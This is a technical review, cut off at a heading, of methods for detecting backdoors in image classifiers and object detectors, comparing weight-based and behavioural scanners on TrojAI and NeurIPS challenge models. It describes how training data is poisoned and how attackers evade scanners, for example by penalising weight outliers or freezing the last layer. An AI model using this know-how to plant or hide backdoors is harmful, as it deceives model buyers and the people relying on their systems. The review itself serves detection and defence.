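# Detecting backdoors in object detectors and in classifiers with several poisoned classes: weight-based and behavioural methods compared

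## Backdoors in classifiers and object detectors

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a small coloured patch on a road sign or a colour filter over a whole photograph. Without the trigger, the model works as its user expects, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

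Research on backdoors in vision began with image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Object detectors, which driver-assistance systems and surveillance cameras rely on, find the objects in a picture, draw a box around each and label every box. A scanner is a method that judges whether a model contains a backdoor, ideally before anyone uses the model. Some scanners examine the model's weights, which are its learned parameters, and others examine how the model responds to inputs. Researchers built most scanners of both kinds for classifiers in which one trigger leads to one wrong label. Many backdoors in detectors do not fit this pattern, and neither do classifiers with several poisoned classes.

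### How a backdoor gets in

The usual route is data poisoning. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, worked it out for object detectors. The attacker picks a small share of the training images, the poisoning rate, and blends the trigger into each one:

$$x_{\text{poisoned}} = \alpha \, x_{\text{trigger}} + (1-\alpha)\, x$$

Here α sets how visible the trigger is; at α = 1 the trigger completely covers the pixels beneath it. The attacker then relabels those images with the desired wrong answer and mixes them back into the clean data. A model trained normally on this mixture learns both its task and the link between the trigger and the wrong answer. Fine-tuning the infected detectors on a second, clean dataset did not remove the backdoor.

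Attackers differ in how much they control. Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset but takes no part in training. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *ODSCAN*, a scanner for detectors, assume one who runs the whole training process and supplies the trained model. Such an attacker can also train the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, so that a scanner that recovers only an approximate pattern misses the backdoor. Attackers can also insert backdoors without poisoned data, for example by editing the weights directly or altering the network's architecture. An altered architecture is comparatively easy to spot, because the buyer can compare it with the published design.

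The standard measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor takes effect.

### What the defender has to work with

The defender has a finished model from a third party, a few clean images and no triggered ones. TrojAI, a United States government research programme on trojan detection, starts from this situation. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that organisations that buy a model or download it from a public repository seldom see the training data or pipeline.

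Within that position, the defender's resources vary, and they determine which scanners the defender can run. Cheng and colleagues give the defender the model's parameters and usually 20 clean images per class. The method in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does not require the parameters, but it does require the detector's intermediate predictions and a count of how often each class occurred in the training data. In *UMD*, which presents a scanner for classifiers with many poisoned classes, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) assume the defender has no clean model for comparison, because a defender who had one could use it for the task instead of the suspect model.

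Unlike scanning, some defences work while the model is running. Chan and colleagues' own defence, Detector Cleanse, flags individual images whose predicted boxes show abnormal entropy. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) corrupts each incoming image and then restores it to try to destroy the trigger. During an attack, both defences process an image that contains the trigger, whereas a scanner must determine whether a model has a backdoor without any example of the trigger.

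A backdoor detection method must also avoid flagging models that are merely flawed. Reese and colleagues point out that a badly trained network can look trojaned if it regularly mistakes one class for another, and that a sound network can too if someone finds a patch after training that happens to fool it. The programme's test team therefore tried to make its models accurate and reasonably robust, but false alarms remained a major problem.

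### From image to boxes

Cheng and colleagues divide object detection into two phases. In the first, the forward pass, the network turns the image into a large, fixed number of candidate boxes, each with four coordinates, a class and a confidence score. Cheng and colleagues call these boxes anchors, while Wang and colleagues call them pre-NMS predictions. SSD, a widely used detector, produces 8,732 of them for a 300-by-300-pixel image.

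Post-processing then discards nearly all of these candidate boxes. A confidence filter removes every box that scores below a threshold, usually 0.05. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. When two boxes of the same class overlap enough, it keeps the more confident one. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual cut-off is 0.5. On COCO, a standard photograph collection with 80 object classes, an SSD model keeps about eight boxes per image.

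Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a bear and four candidate boxes. The filter drops two of them, one labelled "kite" with confidence 0.01 and one labelled "bear" with 0.02. The other two are labelled "bear", with 0.73 and 0.92, and overlap almost completely, so NMS keeps only the box at 0.92 and shows it to the user.

The filter and NMS are yes-or-no steps with no gradient, so a gradient-based scanner cannot work backwards through them and has to operate on the candidates. A scanner can also inspect thousands of candidates whose class scores never reach the user, and a backdoor may leave traces in those scores even when the final boxes look normal.

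A one-stage object detector, such as SSD or YOLO, predicts classes and boxes directly from its feature maps. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first runs a region proposal network, which proposes regions that may contain an object, and then a classification head, which labels and adjusts each proposal. Both designs end with non-maximum suppression (NMS). DETR is a newer detector that uses the transformer architecture. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as predicting the set of objects directly, without predefined anchor boxes or NMS. A backdoor scanner that compares the two stages of Faster R-CNN therefore cannot be used on YOLO, which has only one stage, and a scanner that relies on a dense grid of candidates may not find one in DETR.

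### What a trigger can do to a detector

In a classifier a backdoor has one possible effect, a wrong label. Detectors allow several, and most of the vocabulary for them goes back to the four attacks that Chan and colleagues defined. Each is a different way of rewriting the training labels:

- **Object generation.** The attacker puts the trigger at a random spot and adds a box of the target class around it. The detector learns to see, say, a person on an empty motorway.
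- **Regional misclassification.** The trigger goes on the top-left corner of each object that does not already belong to the target class. The boxes stay where they are and their class changes.
- **Global misclassification.** A single trigger in the corner of the image changes the class of every object in it.
- **Object disappearance.** The trigger goes on objects of one class, and the attacker deletes their boxes from the label.

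*BadDet+* (2026), a later attack framework, still describes regional misclassification and disappearance as the two most prominent types. The TrojAI programme added a type that Chan and colleagues did not have, localisation, in which the trigger shifts a box up, down, left or right by the box's own size. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, which describes the programme's second round on detectors, lists it alongside misclassification, evasion (disappearance) and injection (appearance).

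Scene-level attacks affect objects across the whole image instead of one object near the trigger. Global misclassification is an early example. *Detector Collapse* (2024) presents two more destructive attacks, SPONGE, which floods the output with false boxes, and BLINDING, which makes all objects undetectable. They cut the performance of a Faster R-CNN model by about 99.9% on PASCAL VOC, a smaller photograph collection with 20 classes.

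The word "global" has a different meaning in each of three sources. Reese and colleagues call a classifier trigger global if it works on objects of any class. In TrojAI's detector rounds, a global trigger changes every box of one source class in the image. Chan and colleagues' global attack changes every object, whatever its class.

If each effect needed its own scanner, the defender would have to run them all in turn. Cheng and colleagues avoid this with a general definition. Take an image x with a trigger t stamped on it. Write M for the forward pass and P for the post-processing, so that P(M(x ⊕ t)) is the final list of boxes. The attacked object has box $b_m$ and source class $y_v$; the trigger occupies box $b_t$; the target class is $y_t$. The backdoor has worked if

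$$(b_m, y_v) \notin P(M(x \oplus t)) \quad\text{and}\quad (F(b_m, b_t),\, y_t) \in P(M(x \oplus t)).$$

The correct box is gone, and a box of the target class is present at a position given by the rule F, which depends on the attack. F returns the object's own box for misclassification, and the trigger's box when the attack makes an object appear at the trigger.

The definition covers every case because it treats background as a class. The detector already labels a candidate box "background" when it shows no object. An object disappears when its box changes from its true class to background, and a false object appears when a background box changes to the target class. A moved box combines both changes, since the original box becomes background and a nearby background box takes over its class.

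| Effect | Class change | Where the new box is |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | source → target | on the object |
| Disappearance | source → background | no visible box |
| Appearance | background → target | at the trigger, at a fixed place or relative to an object |
| Moved box | source → background, and background → source | beside the object |

This definition turns a problem about geometry into one about classification, for which search methods already exist. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that it will cover future attacks, and it already fits scene-level attacks poorly. One can write BLINDING as "every class to background" and SPONGE as "background to anything", but then no particular pair of classes stands out for a scanner to find. This mismatch is central to Wang and colleagues' case for a different kind of test.

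### Which classes the trigger connects

Besides its effect, a backdoor has a class mapping: which source classes go to which targets. A poisoned class is one that is the source or the target of at least one trigger. Xiang and colleagues describe a backdoor with a single trigger as a set of ordered pairs (source, target). No class may be its own target, and no source may occur twice, since one trigger on one class cannot produce two answers. Within those rules the common mappings are these:

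- **All-to-one.** Every other class goes to the same target. If only some classes do, the name is X-to-one.
- **One-to-one.** One source goes to one target, and the trigger does nothing on other classes.
- **All-to-all.** Every class is a source, and each has its assigned target.
- **Arbitrary, or X2X.** Any number of sources, each with any target. The other mappings are special cases of this one.

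The scheme does not cover attacks that map one source class to several targets, because these need several triggers. TrojAI built models with such backdoors. In an example from Reese and colleagues, the model classifies objects of class 2 as class 3 or class 4 depending on whether a red or a blue polygon is present. The programme put up to four triggers into one classifier. According to NIST, even a polygon of the same shape and colour can lead to different targets depending on its position on the object.

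A one-to-one backdoor also takes deliberate work to train. If every training image with a trigger patch has the same wrong label, the model may learn to give that label to any object with the patch. TrojAI's test team therefore also put triggers on objects of other classes and left their labels correct, so that the model had to learn the combination of trigger and source class. A defender who puts the right trigger on an object of the wrong class will not activate the backdoor.

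The mapping determines how many hypotheses a scanner has to consider. With the 80 classes of COCO, an all-to-one attack gives 80 hypotheses, one for each possible target. If the attack may be one-to-one, there are 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs. Including background as a class raises the number to 81 × 80 = 6,480, because it adds 80 possible disappearances and 80 possible appearances.

In an arbitrary mapping, a single trigger can leave each of the 80 classes unchanged or map it to any of the 79 others. This gives 80⁸⁰ − 1 possible backdoors, a number with 153 digits. No scanner can try them all, so it has to test pairs of source and target classes and then work out which pairs belong to the same backdoor.

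TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model in its detector rounds, which leaves less than a tenth of a second per pair even with only 6,480 pairs to test. The count also excludes position. An image of 300 by 300 pixels contains about two billion possible boxes, and in principle the trigger could occupy any of them and a box could move to any of them.

Testing many pairs also raises the number of false alarms. If a test of one pair raises a false alarm once in a thousand times, a clean model with 6,480 pairs would produce six or seven on average. Xiang and colleagues report that false alarms arise in clean classifiers because some class pairs are so close that a very small change to the image turns one into the other, which a naive search over pairs flags as a backdoor.

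### Two questions about every scanner

Researchers categorise scanners differently. Reese and colleagues contrast weight analysis with trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small input change that causes the suspected misbehaviour. Xiang and colleagues contrast the same search, which they call reverse-engineering, with meta-classification, in which a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models classifies a new one. Cheng and colleagues treat weight analysis and meta-classification as a single category. Much of this confusion goes away if we ask separately what a scanner observes and whether it needs reference models (models already known to be clean or backdoored).

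The answers are independent of each other, and all four combinations exist.

| | Needs reference models | Needs none |
|---|---|---|
| **Observes parameters** (weight-based) | Classifiers trained on weight statistics; linear classification of the weights | Trojan Signatures, an outlier test on the last layer |
| **Observes responses** (behavioural) | Classifiers trained on reconstructed triggers or on patterns of misclassification | Trigger inversion, as in ODSCAN and UMD; Wang and colleagues' test of class frequencies |

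Most weight-based methods are in the top left cell. They compute features such as means, norms and singular values from the weights of each reference model, then train an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Linear classification uses the weights themselves as features. Trojan Signatures, in the top right cell, uses the fact that in all-to-one backdoors the target class tends to have unusually large positive weights in the network's final layer. A standard outlier test on the sum of weights for each class can identify the target class in a single model.

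Among the behavioural methods, trigger inversion can judge a model without reference to others, but some versions add a trained classifier. TopoTrigger, from the research institute SRI, reconstructs several candidate triggers and passes their shape, colour and effect to a network trained on reference models. For TrojAI's second object-detector round, SRI built another scanner that records how often triggered inputs cause objects of each class to be detected as each other class, and trains a network on those tables. Reese and colleagues classify this second scanner as weight analysis, but it uses only the model's responses, so any comparison that counts its score as a weight-based result is wrong.

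A detection method can need access to a model's weights without using them as evidence of a backdoor. ODSCAN needs the parameters to compute gradients through the network, but it flags a model because an inverted trigger changes the model's output. Zeng and colleagues describe ODSCAN as a method that inspects internal parameters, which is true of the access it needs but misleading about its evidence. A defender who can only send images to a remote service can use neither a weight-based scanner, which has to read the weights, nor ODSCAN, which has to compute gradients.

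The table makes the columns look more distinct than they are. A scanner that produces a suspicion score still needs a threshold. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues set each method's threshold to the value that gave the best accuracy on the same models they were evaluating. They also tested a version that uses only clean models. Trojan Signatures works better with a threshold tuned on known models. "Needs none" therefore means that the method isn't built around a trained classifier, and a defender with a single suspect model may still have to guess the threshold.

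### The TrojAI programme

Most direct comparisons between weight-based and behavioural scanners come from TrojAI. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research funder for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, each with a new set of models. The rounds began with image classifiers and later covered language models, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware filters. The test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

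Each round normally had a training set, a test set and a holdout set of models. NIST published the training set, with the answers, so that teams could develop their scanners on it. It kept the test set on its own machines, where it ran the teams' software without a network connection and returned a score. This prevented anyone from examining the test models by hand, and it matched the programme's aim of an automatic check. Teams could still overfit to the test set, because they could submit about twice a day and keep whatever changes raised their scores. The holdout set was used to measure this overfitting.

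Two rounds dealt with object detectors. Round 10 used COCO images and a small set of architectures. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the official data record, lists 144 training models, half of them poisoned. Round 13 was designed to be harder. It combined SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR with synthetic street scenes and aerial photographs, and it included decoys, which are triggers that change nothing, either in an invalid form or in clean models. Sources disagree about its size. The final report by Reese and colleagues lists 121 training, 185 test and 180 holdout models, while NIST's page for the round lists 128, 192 and 192. Cheng and colleagues, who took part, give 185 as the number of training models, which is the final report's figure for the test set.

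A scanner in TrojAI returns a probability that the model is trojaned, and the programme scored these probabilities in two ways. Cross-entropy was the main measure at first. For a model with true status y (1 for trojaned, 0 for clean) and reported probability p, it is

$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right],$$

averaged over all models, and lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are expensive: a clean model with a reported probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and one with 0.99 costs 4.6, although the verdict is equally wrong in both cases. Reese and colleagues found that early scanners often gave the right verdict with poorly calibrated probabilities. Teams spent much of their time adjusting the numbers, and learned to cap them so that no single mistake could ruin the average.

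The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure. This is the chance that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a scanner that reports 0.60 for every backdoored model and 0.55 for every clean one has a perfect ROC-AUC, yet its cross-entropy is about 0.65, barely better than answering 0.5 throughout. ROC-AUC is the fairer way to compare how well different kinds of evidence distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. However, it does not provide a threshold, which a buyer needs to decide whether to accept or reject a single model.

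## The case for reading the weights

When an attacker poisons the training data but leaves the architecture unchanged, the whole backdoor is in the model's parameters. A scanner that reads the parameters can therefore look for it without images or assumptions about what the trigger looks like. It also does not have to try thousands of class pairs or guess where in a street scene a patch might sit. An attack must change the weights whether its trigger is a yellow square or a colour filter, although the two are very different targets for a search through possible images.

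Reading weights can also be very fast. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, timed several scanners on the same classifiers. Their own scanner, which reads only the last layer, took about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion scanner, searches for a trigger for each class in turn. Running on a graphics card, it took 383 seconds per model for CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes), 73 minutes for GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) and more than a day for TinyImageNet (200 classes).

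Poisoning changes a model's parameters, but so does a different random seed or a different order of training images. Two clean models can differ in all of their millions of weights, so a difference in weights alone is not evidence of a backdoor. A weight-based scanner must rely on a difference that recurs in backdoored models and is rare in clean ones, and only experiments can show whether one exists.

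### Trojan Signatures: the target's row in the last layer

In most classifiers the last layer is a matrix with one row of weights per class. The rest of the network turns the image into a list of numbers, the features **z**, and the score for a class is the sum of those features weighted by that class's row. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out what poisoning does to the rows. One step of ordinary training changes row i as follows:

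$$\mathbf{W}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{W}_i + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y_i-\hat y_i)\,\mathbf{z}\right]$$

Here η is the learning rate, $y_i$ is 1 if the image's label is i and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network currently assigns to class i. The difference $y_i-\hat y_i$ is positive only for images labelled i, so over training, row i accumulates positive multiples of the features of those images and negative multiples of the features of all others.

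In clean training data, the images labelled i all show the same kind of thing. With an all-to-one backdoor, the images labelled with the target class t include triggered pictures of every class. A small patch hides little of the picture, so a triggered stop sign still has most of the features of a stop sign. Its features are **z** + **δ**, where **z** is the features of the clean image and **δ** is the change the trigger causes. Training therefore adds positive multiples of features from the whole dataset to row t, while every other row gets them only from its own class. Most networks pass their features through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the features are never negative and the extra additions raise the average weight of row t.

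To find such a row, Fields and colleagues compute the average weight of each row, sort the averages from smallest $w_{(1)}$ to largest $w_{(C)}$, and apply Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for one outlier in a small sample:

$$Q = \frac{w_{(C)} - w_{(C-1)}}{w_{(C)} - w_{(1)}}$$

Suppose a model has eight classes, and its largest row average is 0.030, the next largest 0.010 and the smallest −0.006. Then Q = 0.020 / 0.036 = 0.56. This exceeds the test's published threshold of 0.468 for eight values at 90% confidence, so the scanner flags the model without comparing it to any other, and names the class with the largest average as the target.

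Fields and colleagues tried this on 174 trojaned and 502 clean classifiers from an early TrojAI round. With polygon patches as triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned models and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones, and the paper's headline claim rests on these figures. Models with photographic filters as triggers were harder to detect. The paper's text reports 2% missed at 9% false alarms, but its table of error rates gives 16.3% missed at that false-alarm rate, which is more plausible given how far the scores of trojaned and clean models overlap. By the table's figure, the test still caught about five in six of these models, although a filter changes every pixel in a way that depends on the picture and the test was given no information that triggers might be filters.

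On GTSRB, all 40 trojaned models scored above all 20 clean ones. Their triggers ranged from 2 × 2 to 12 × 12 pixels and were placed in different corners. The target's row stood out whether the attacker chose a class with 210 training images or one with 2,250. Q also tended to rise with the share of poisoned images, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. An attacker who poisons more images to make a trigger more reliable may therefore also make the backdoor easier to detect.

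The test missed the poisoning in a model that estimates people's ages. Poisoning had raised the average of the target's row, as the theory predicts, and lowered the others. But the target's row had started out unusually low, so even after the rise it was not an outlier. Someone with the clean original could have seen the change by comparing the two models, but the test examines only one.

### How far the signature holds

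The gradient argument assumes one target class, a trigger that works on all other classes, and features that cannot be negative. Within those limits, Yu and colleagues tested it much more widely, on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean classifiers with 12 architectures and many kinds of triggers. Even though they chose the best threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset, the test detected only 64% of the backdoored models, with a false-alarm rate of 11%. It detected every backdoored GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but failed on PreActResNet-18, another common architecture.

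Their explanation starts from what the last layer has to achieve. For a triggered image of class j to come out as class t, the target's score must win by some margin m:

$$(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\mathbf{z} + (\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} + (b_t-b_j) > m$$

The first term reflects the image without the trigger and favours class j, so the other two terms must outweigh it for the backdoor to work. Training can achieve this by enlarging the weights in the target's row, which usually raises the row average. It can also adjust a few weights in the direction of **δ** without changing the row average, or raise $b_t$, the constant that the layer adds to the target's score. In one ResNet-18 backdoored with a faint pattern blended over the whole image, the target's row average looked normal, but its constant was the largest of all ten classes.

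Yu and colleagues therefore measure more than the average. Their scanner, DFBScanner, computes 62 indicators for each class, including the row's variance and norms, its added constant, and its angle to the other rows. It averages a selection of these into one score per class and compares the scores with the typical profile of clean models. On the same 1,410 models, it found 97.2% of the backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was the same, but the false-alarm rate rose to 4.2%.

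The one-millisecond figure excludes the time Yu and colleagues spent training 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the scanner's indicators and thresholds. The scanner does not seem to depend on having seen each kind of attack, since detection stayed between 88% and 100% on the four datasets when they tuned it on a random half of the attacks. They also tested a version that needs no tuning set. It looks for outliers in a batch of mostly clean models, so a defender with only one suspect model could not use it. With three backdoored models per architecture, it found 17 of 18 on CIFAR-10 and raised no false alarms among 126 clean models.

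An attacker who expects a defender to inspect the last layer can disguise its weights. Fields and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that keeps the target class's average weight close to those of the other classes. The penalty hid the outlier but lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and attack success by 0.8 points. It also shifted a large block of the weights in the target's row to nearly the same small negative value, which is easy to see on a plot. Yu and colleagues instead took the last layer from a clean model and froze it during poisoning. DFBScanner then detected 12% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 2.5% of the GTSRB ones. Freezing the layer also lowered attack success by eight to nine points, but most of the backdoors still worked.

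Outside computer vision, the signature may not appear. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) describes backdoored models that classify software as defective or not. Even when training could change only the final layer, the target class's weights showed no clear shift.

### Statistics from every layer

Freezing the last layer forces the backdoor into earlier layers, so an obvious next step is to read the weights of every layer. Earlier layers have no rows for individual classes, and nobody has an argument as simple as the one above for how a backdoor should change them. The usual approach is to measure many properties of each layer in reference models and use them to train a classifier, which learns which properties indicate a backdoor.

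The properties that Reese and colleagues describe begin with the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of the weights. Others treat the layer as a matrix A and use its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions:

$$\|A\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad \|A\|_* = \sum_k \sigma_k$$

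$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad \text{condition number} = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

The Frobenius and nuclear norms measure a layer's overall size. Stable rank measures how evenly the layer spreads its effect over directions. A matrix with singular values 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 12/4 = 3. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 also has an ordinary rank of 3, but its stable rank is 11/9, or about 1.2, because a single direction dominates. A trigger detector could plausibly add one such dominant direction to a layer.

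The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional block, which must be unfolded into a matrix before a scanner can compute singular values. A block with 64 output channels, 32 input channels and 3 × 3 filters can be unfolded into a 64 × 288 matrix, but other unfoldings are possible and give different singular values. The mean and spread of the weights are the same for every unfolding. A scanner can compute all these numbers for a whole layer or for each channel separately. The per-channel numbers are more sensitive to local changes and provide many more features. The features then go to a standard classifier such as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

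A team from the International Computer Science Institute ran such a scanner in seven TrojAI rounds. Its ROC-AUC was 0.99 on two sets of malware filters, 0.99 and 0.95 on game-playing agents, and 0.95 on language models. On a third set of malware filters, its ROC-AUC was 0.72 and its cross-entropy was 0.97, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Most rounds took between 9 and 50 minutes for all the models together, but one took 34 hours because the scanner computed singular values for many layers. The running time of a weight-based method therefore depends on the statistics it uses.

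It is hard to predict which weight statistics will help detect a backdoor. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored TrojAI image classifiers overlapped so much that classifying by them gave 50% accuracy, no better than chance. This is surprising because a backdoored network must react strongly to a small trigger, and so might be expected to have larger weights. The norms do contain some information about poisoning, since a random forest given each layer's norm separately classified 64% of new models correctly. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong justification for why these features should work.

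### Classifying the weights themselves

A detector can use a model's weights directly when nobody knows which summary of them to compute. Huster and colleagues treat every weight as a feature and test whether a linear classifier can separate clean models from backdoored ones. They train a separate classifier for each architecture because the weights of two models correspond only if their layers have the same shapes. Where a few layers differ in size, as the last layer does when models have different numbers of classes, they leave those layers out. The method can then find a backdoor without the last layer, which Trojan Signatures relies on.

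The procedure has five steps.

1. **Subtract a reference.** If all the models descend from one pretrained network, subtract that network's weights, layer by layer. Write $T_j^i$ for the weights of layer j in model i. What remains is $T_j^i - T_j^{\text{ref}}$, the change that later training made.
2. **Normalise.** Divide each layer's values by their standard deviation. Subtraction alone only moves the origin and cannot make two groups separable that were not separable before. Together with normalisation it puts the pattern of changes on a common scale, whether a model changed a lot or a little.
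3. **Choose layers.** Train a small classifier on each weight tensor (one layer's block of weights or constants) and keep the 25 that do best on models held out from training. Without this step, a block of 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative one of 64.
4. **Choose weights.** Flatten the remaining tensors into one long list. For the weight at position k, calculate how well it separates the two groups on its own, and keep the 1,000 weights with the highest $\sigma_k = \left|\text{AUC}_k - 0.5\right|$. Taking the distance from 0.5 means that a weight which is reliably lower in backdoored models counts as much as one which is reliably higher.
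5. **Fit logistic regression.** Find the coefficients W and constant b that give the lowest average cross-entropy on the reference models, when the scanner reports this probability that model i is backdoored:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(W\cdot x_i+b)}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of 1,000 selected weights for model $i$. To classify a new model, the scanner reads the same 1,000 weights and computes their weighted sum.

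The method needs many reference models because of its fourth step. With ten clean and ten backdoored models, a weight unrelated to the backdoor has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. A network with ten million weights would have about 108 such weights, all ranked at the top of the list. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is far below one. Huster and colleagues found in practice that the method generally needs about 50 training models per architecture. In a language-model round with only about 23 models for each combination of architecture and task, many of the method's classifiers did poorly.

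Given enough models, the weight-based method of Huster and colleagues did very well. On the image classifiers in TrojAI's round 11, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the best competing entry. Without the reference subtraction, it scored 0.97. The subtraction helped more on question-answering models, raising the score from 0.90 to 0.97. Huster and colleagues used the same procedure in every round, while the competing teams had generally tailored their scanners to each one. However, the procedure did little better than guessing on the second set of object detectors.

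### The order of hidden units

The linear method assumes that the weight at position k plays the same role in every model, which is false for models trained from scratch. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 64 units has 64! equivalent arrangements, a number with 90 digits, and the random starting weights determine which one training reaches.

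A tiny example shows the damage. Take a hidden layer with two units and two incoming weights each. In a clean model one unit has the weights (0.2, −0.1) and the other (0.5, 0.3). In a backdoored model the first weight of each unit has moved, giving (−0.2, −0.1) and (0.9, 0.3). Each model can appear in either order:

| Model | Weights as stored | Weights after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2, −0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
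| Clean, units swapped | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 | −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Backdoored | −0.2, −0.1, 0.9, 0.3 | −0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.9 |
| Backdoored, units swapped | 0.9, 0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.9 |

No linear rule can separate the clean models from the backdoored ones using the weights as stored. The average of the two clean lists is (0.35, 0.1, 0.35, 0.1), and so is the average of the two backdoored lists, so any flat boundary with both clean models on one side also has at least one backdoored model on that side. After sorting, a linear rule can separate them, because the last number is 0.5 in both clean models and 0.9 in both backdoored ones.

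Huster and colleagues flatten every tensor and sort its values. Each position then holds a quantile of the layer's weights, such as the largest value or the median, which can be compared between models regardless of the order of their units. However, sorting discards the information about which weight belonged to which unit. They also tried sorting along separate dimensions, using singular vectors, and aligning the models with each other beforehand, but none of these reliably beat plain sorting.

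Another option is a classifier whose output cannot depend on the order of the units. Reese and colleagues report that SRI built one that takes in raw weight matrices. On small PDF-malware filters it scored 0.80, against 0.67 for the team's version based on histograms of weights and singular values. The raw-weight classifier does not scale well, since ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics card.

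### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The best public test of these ideas on models without a common ancestor comes from a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023). The organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, and gave participants a third of the 3,000, labelled as clean or trojaned. The triggers were random patches or faint random patterns over the whole image, and each trojan had one target class. To make the trojans harder to detect, the organisers started each trojaned network from a clean one, penalised it for looking different from clean networks, and trained it to ignore patterns that resembled the trigger.

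Huster and colleagues ran their classifier on these models with and without sorting. Each task had 250 labelled models, and they repeatedly held out a tenth for evaluation. The table also includes their results for TrojAI's round 11, whose models all started from pretrained networks.

| Models | Task | ROC-AUC unsorted | ROC-AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, small convolutional network | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
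| 2022 challenge, ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge, ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge, vision transformer | GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

On two of the four challenge tasks, the unsorted classifier performed near or below chance, and sorting turned it into a good scanner. Sorting hurt on the fine-tuned models, because their units had stayed in their original positions and sorting discarded that useful information. The size of the loss is uncertain. On TrojAI's own test server, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 in round 11, but sorting lowered the score on the question-answering models from 0.97 to 0.81.

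Other participants in the challenge did even better, and the winning team, from the company Exness, had a ROC-AUC of 0.9998. Neural Cleanse scored 0.74, and MNTD, a behavioural meta-classifier, scored 0.63. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Exness computed simple summary statistics for each layer and trained simple regression models on them, which worked well on the digits and on both CIFAR datasets. In a final round, the organisers used another team's method for fooling detectors. Neural Cleanse fell to 0.60 and MNTD to 0.50, while a team from Indiana University reached 1.00 with a deep network that took the parameters as input. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters.

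That is probably the strongest single result in favour of reading weights. However, most winning entries mixed methods, and Exness also used trigger inversion somewhere in its work, so 0.9998 is not purely a weight-based score. More importantly, the winners had hundreds of labelled examples of the trojans they were looking for, whereas Neural Cleanse needs none. The organisers had also built the trojans to evade existing detectors.

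There is encouraging evidence that a weight-based scanner can detect backdoors whose triggers it hasn't seen. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, using a checkerboard trigger in some and a watermark in others. They fitted their classifier to one trigger and tested it on the other. It scored between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without. At least in this small setting, the two triggers left similar patterns in the weights.

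### Why a shared pretrained model helps

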